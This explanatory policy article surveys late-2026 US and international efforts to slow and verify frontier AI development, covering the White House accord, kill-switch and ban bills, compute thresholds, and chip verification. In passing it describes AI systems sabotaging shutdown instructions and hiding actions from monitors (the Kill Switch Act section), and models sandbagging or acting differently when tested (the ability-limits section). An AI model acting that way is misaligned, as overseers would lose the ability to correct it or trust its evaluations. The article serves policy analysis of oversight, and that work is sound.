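The administration's policy of allowing chip sales to China fits poorly with the argument that nothing matters more than staying ahead. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell one of its advanced models to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says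 it has since halted shipments of the model concerned. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord covers today's frontier models, not just future AI that surpasses people. Its title is misleading because Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

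Infosecurity Magazine sets out the four layers of control that companies should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, particularly in hacking, biology and chemical threats. They should also stop models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
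3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord contains no penalties or new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it provides for no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own evaluator. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

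None of the four layers limits speed. A company could comply with all of them and still develop AI twice as fast as the year before. The accord could slow development indirectly if an auditor found a serious problem and the company stopped work to fix it, but the company would decide whether to stop.

The signatories and their critics disagree about whether the accord is enough. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. The accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning the four steps into law.

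The SI Force, the White House body in charge of AI, has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The accord has no penalty for missing the deadline, but having a date makes it much easier to see who has complied.

### Bills about incidents and bans

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after a dangerous incident. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives in July. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million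 a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company itself would carry out a government order, and officials could check its compliance through audits and on-site inspections. An order could follow an incident such as an AI sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or accidentally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger, so it might begin by disabling one ability or cutting the computing power available to the system.

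"Slow down" in this bill means running an existing system at reduced capacity, and the company could keep training the next one. The bill might not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others, whereas the break-in began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model.

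Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop a real emergency. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he predicts that officials would be more likely to misuse it, and that companies would meet the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. His objection about speed has some force against an AI that spreads within minutes, but less against one that misbehaves for days while its developer hesitates.

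Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had safety rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and courts could dissolve companies that did. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety systems, according to Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

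The ban's scope would depend heavily on its definition of superintelligence. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reports that the term means AI that exceeds human performance in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. But MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a summary that also covers AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might argue that some 2026 models already fit the wider definition. Unless the bill named a test and a threshold score, a developer couldn't be sure before training whether a model would be legal.

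Two Senate bills failed in September, each because one senator objected. A bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would have required a kill switch in every advanced model. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it because it might also apply to products such as prescription-checking software, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, then tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have required safety reviews. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected on 29 September, the day of the White House accord, as Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*.

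Both sponsors had asked for unanimous consent, which skips debate and fails if any senator objects, so the failures don't show that most senators opposed either bill. Cruz has since said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

### Bills about testing and speed

Three broader bills were under consideration in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models tested and block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, and the first to address the pace of development directly. Its draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, make companies state and respect limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities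 or on inputs" to frontier development. The centre could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Most of these measures would take effect only 18 months after the bill became law. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow 32-fold in that period. But the commerce secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately.

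| Bill | Main sponsors | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Emergency orders to slow or shut down a system | In a House committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | Introduced, with little chance in this Congress |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Warner (D) | Mandatory safety reviews | Blocked on 29 September |
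| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (R) | A kill switch that companies control | Blocked on 16 September |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Government testing, and possible limits on speed | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Government approval before a model's release | Newly proposed |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (D) | Outside evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Under revision |

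Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect put the administration's current approach into law. In June, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Approval before release can delay a product, but the company can meanwhile use the model internally to help build the next one.

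Bills that haven't passed by 3 January expire with the present Congress. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats then take over both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need the support of at least four Republican senators. To override a veto from Trump, they would need two thirds of each chamber, which means winning over 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Public support for regulation may help, but the Associated Press found no consensus in Congress on which ideas to adopt, or on whether a federal law should cancel state rules.

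A new campaign group, Irreplaceable, wants to halt all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. A pause would ease the problem of the 18-month delay, but Congress would first have to agree to it.

### Talks with China and Britain's plan

The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents when President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the US government also announced regular talks on AI. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, for example, officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident. That could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would not slow anyone's research. A few days later, Trump told reporters that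 he hadn't wanted to do anything with China "because we're leading", according to Rugaber and colleagues.

The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said more specifically that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. However, Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included that agreement.

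On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that the country would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a wider agreement called the "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office, lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

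| Statement | Form | Does it limit the pace of AI? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed text, voluntary | No |
| US-China incident channel and talks | Announced agreement to communicate | No |
| Need for "joint guardrails" | Trump's remark | No details |
| AI "always under human control" | China's published account | No |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's remark | No, it concerns how armed forces use AI |
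| Manchester Compact | British plan for 2027 | Not among its announced subjects |

The accord is the only signed text in this table, and China isn't a party to it. The remarks still matter, because leaders rarely negotiate over something they have publicly dismissed. But two governments can both endorse "human control" when one means that a person can switch an AI off and the other means that a person approves every important decision.

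Turning such phrases into a treaty could take a long time. The START treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, took nine years of intermittent negotiation, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It. That proposed treaty against superintelligence is based on the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, and governments that don't believe this would have less reason to hurry.

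### The four parts of a verifiable limit

An agreement to slow down needs a quantity to limit, a threshold, a way to observe whether anyone has crossed it, and a consequence for crossing it. For a road speed limit, these might be a car's speed, 50 kilometres an hour, a camera, and a fine. A promise to keep AI "under human control" does not yet specify any of the four.

Among the American proposals, the SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to limiting the pace of AI development. The regulator could limit either the growth of abilities or the inputs to development. Evaluators inside each company would monitor compliance, and the government could block a model's release. But the draft leaves the threshold to the regulator, so nobody can tell yet how much the law would slow development.

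Consequences have to be large enough to deter violations. The highest fine in the Kill Switch Act, $20 million a day, comes to $7.3 billion a year. That is under 0.4% of the $2 trillion valuation Anthropic was hoping for, so a company that expected a decisive lead might simply pay. Dissolving the company, as Sanders and Casar propose, would be harder to treat as a business expense. No court could impose either penalty on a country. If one country broke an agreement, the other would most likely start racing again, and might also impose sanctions or tighter export controls.

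### Limiting computation

The easiest quantity to define is training computation, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Inspectors can estimate it from the equipment:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

Suppose a chip can carry out 10^15 operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that capacity. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. A computer of that size uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide. An inspector can also calculate the number of operations before the run begins, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until someone has trained it.

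Governments have used training compute to decide which models to regulate. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and California's law on frontier AI uses the same number. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10^25, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model could pose a systemic risk.

Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) raises a serious problem for such thresholds. Its author, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders have typically overestimated how much computation Anthropic used. If California counts operations the same way Kaplan does, most of these models fall below its threshold.

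Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in AI's abilities to better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so that the same level of ability takes a sixth of the computation. After t years, a model that once took C operations takes

C / 6^t

The table applies this to a run of 10^26 operations, using the same chips as in the example above.

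| When the run takes place | Operations for the same ability | Chips for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | about 29,000 |
| One year later | 1.7 × 10^25 | about 4,800 |
| Two years later | 2.8 × 10^24 | about 800 |

The result is sensitive to how fast efficiency improves. If efficiency only tripled each year, the same ability would take 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years, or about 3,200 chips. If it improved tenfold each year, 10^24 operations and fewer than 300 chips would be enough.

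A fixed cap would still slow progress, because companies couldn't add more computation on top of better algorithms. If they would otherwise use four times as much computation each year, the sixfold gain in efficiency would make that equivalent to a 24-fold increase. Under a fixed cap, only the sixfold gain would remain. The authorities would have to divide the cap by six every year to hold abilities still. To let the equivalent computation double each year, they would have to cut the cap by two thirds each year.

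They would also have to know the current rate of improvement, which companies have good reason to keep secret. And a cap on individual training runs doesn't cover the experiments through which researchers find better algorithms. Kaplan calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a limit on a company's total research computation could slow both training and the discovery of better methods. Such a limit would need much more intrusive accounting, though, because the company would have to separate the computation it uses for research from what it uses to serve customers.

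Governments could also regulate how companies divide their computation. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic spent 6% of its research and development computation on safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). If a rule raised that share to 25% and the total stayed the same, the computation left for everything else would fall by about a fifth. But a company could relabel ordinary work as safety work, because some work, such as making a model follow instructions better, can be both.

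### Limiting abilities or automated research

A limit on abilities wouldn't need to change when algorithms became more efficient. If the concern is that AI could break into a power grid, a test of hacking ability measures that risk more directly than a count of operations does. An agreement could also limit how fast abilities grow, for example by allowing METR's time horizon to double no more than once a year.

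Test results depend on how testers run the test, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-5.6 Sol's two time horizons showed, so a treaty would have to specify those details in advance. A company could also train a model to do badly on the official test, or the model might recognise that it was being tested and behave differently. The result also comes only after training, when a copy of the forbidden model already exists.

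Inspectors would need access to unreleased models as well. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's progress can't be read as one jump and otherwise steady improvement once METR's data on the company's internal models are included, although its public models alone would allow that reading. A limit on products alone would therefore miss the models that matter most for automated research.

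Some proposals would limit AI research done by AI systems, and Anthropic has begun publishing a measure of it. Infobae reports that Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and plays some part in more than 90%. The measure depends heavily on how "led" is defined, as the gap between these figures shows. If an agreement capped the AI-led share at 30%, a company could stay under the cap by having an employee approve each of the AI's decisions and counting the work as human-led.

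Other companies measure automation differently. Google DeepMind counts the code changes that need human involvement, and OpenAI counts the days of work its agents do for each day worked by a person. An inspector couldn't tell from these figures which company had automated the most. A common definition would have to cover choosing experiments as well as writing code, and evaluators would have to check each company's figures against records of what people and AI agents did.

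Even a company's own threshold can be unclear. Mowshowitz recounts that Anthropic had warned investors it might soon meet its definition of dramatic acceleration, but Ajeya Cotra of METR read the same definition alongside METR's findings and thought the company already had. Both were well informed and had access to much of the same evidence, and neither had a rival government's motive to allege cheating.

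| Quantity | What inspectors would examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Chips, electricity and records of training runs | The same ability takes less computation each year |
| Abilities | Results of agreed tests on internal and public models | Results depend on the set-up and arrive after training |
| AI's share of research | Work logs, and interviews with staff | Companies can reclassify work |

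Because these limits have different weaknesses, a combination would be harder to evade than any single limit. For example, a large computer could trigger inspections, while regulators used tests to decide what a company could do with the model. A low threshold for inspection would also still work after some gains in efficiency, since it would catch models well below the frontier, but regulators would have to inspect many projects that posed little danger.

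### Checking chips in another country

Companies can invite evaluators into their offices, but rival governments are unlikely to give each other's inspectors such free access. Research on verification therefore focuses on AI chips, which are physical, expensive and made by only a few companies. Inspectors would have to count and locate the chips, check what they are used for and look for hidden ones.

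Checking a chip's location is the most developed part of verification. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge that can be answered only with the chip's secret key, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If the reply arrives after four thousandths, the chip can't be more than 600 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A cheat could try to copy the key to a machine closer to the server, so the method depends on how well the key is protected.

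Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has started to require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Lawmakers want to add provisions from the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, shows why such measures are needed. It faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. American officials spent months investigating it before the Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist in November.

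A chip's location alone doesn't show who is using it or what it is computing. For example, until the Commerce Department issued a new rule on 16 November, Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check what chips are computing. Chips would save occasional snapshots of the model they were training, and the developer would hand over a record of the training run. Inspectors could then repeat a small, randomly chosen part of the run and see whether they got the same result.

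Random checks can be surprisingly powerful. If a fraction f of the chips on a list is doing forbidden work and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of missing all the cheating is

(1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips on the list are being used to cheat, checking 300 at random leaves only about a 5% chance of finding none of them, even if the list contains hundreds of thousands of chips. But inspectors sample only from the list, so no number of checks will cover a data centre that a government never declares.

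*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) looks for ways to close such gaps. It describes six largely independent layers of verification for work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. With several layers, each can be imperfect. Three independent methods that each had a 40% chance of catching a violation would together catch it 78% of the time, well above the 50% that was enough to deter cheating in the simple prisoner's dilemma. If a single weakness defeated all three, however, the real figure would be much closer to 40%.

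Baker and colleagues are optimistic that countries could eventually verify an agreement this way, but some of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced a serious attack. Several problems remain unsolved:

- **Old chips.** Millions of chips are already in use without the necessary security features, so inspectors would have to attach devices to them or rely on people.
- **Training that looks like ordinary use.** A model attempts tasks during reinforcement learning just as it does when serving customers, so a data centre licensed only to run finished models might secretly be improving one.
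- **Secrets.** An inspector who can see a training run may learn how to copy it. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a similar reason for the cuts to METR's report, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked giving others a roadmap, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.
- **Chips made outside the system.** Export controls may limit how many chips China has, but they also encourage it to make its own, and American companies can't build monitoring features into those.

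### Cheating and the concentration of power

The most common objection to an agreement is that a rival would cheat, which better algorithms make easier over time. If a model that takes 29,000 chips to train today takes only 800 in two years, a secret project would need less than a thousandth of the number that the Commerce Department had approved for Chinese buyers by May. Inspectors might well overlook a building that holds only 800 chips.

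How much this matters depends on what the agreement forbids. An agreement to stop the frontier from advancing might survive some small-scale cheating for a few years. A cheat with 800 chips could reproduce today's abilities in two years, but overtaking those who had reached that level legally would take a larger project. A ban on an ability that already exists, such as designing dangerous viruses, would become harder to enforce every year.

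Speed of detection matters as well as certainty. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, joint pacing can break down if a rival's progress stays hidden for too long. An agreement that let inspectors visit a suspicious site within a week would give a cheat much less time to build a lead than one that required months of negotiation over each visit. But governments also have secret military sites unrelated to AI, which they would resist opening at short notice.

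Strict controls raise the opposite worry, that whoever runs them would have too much power. An authority that could switch off chips remotely to enforce a treaty could also silence a political opponent's company or cripple another country's hospitals. Baker and colleagues warn that verification would need safeguards against abuse and the concentration of power. Thierer's objection to the Kill Switch Act is a domestic version of the same concern. A treaty that allowed only a few licensed companies to work at the frontier would also protect them from competition.

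Some designs would reduce this danger. Chips could require approval from several governments before shutting down, so that no government could misuse the power alone, though any of them could veto a justified shutdown. Or the chips could record their activity but include no way for anyone to shut them down. That would make abuse much harder, but governments would have to decide how to respond when the records showed a violation.
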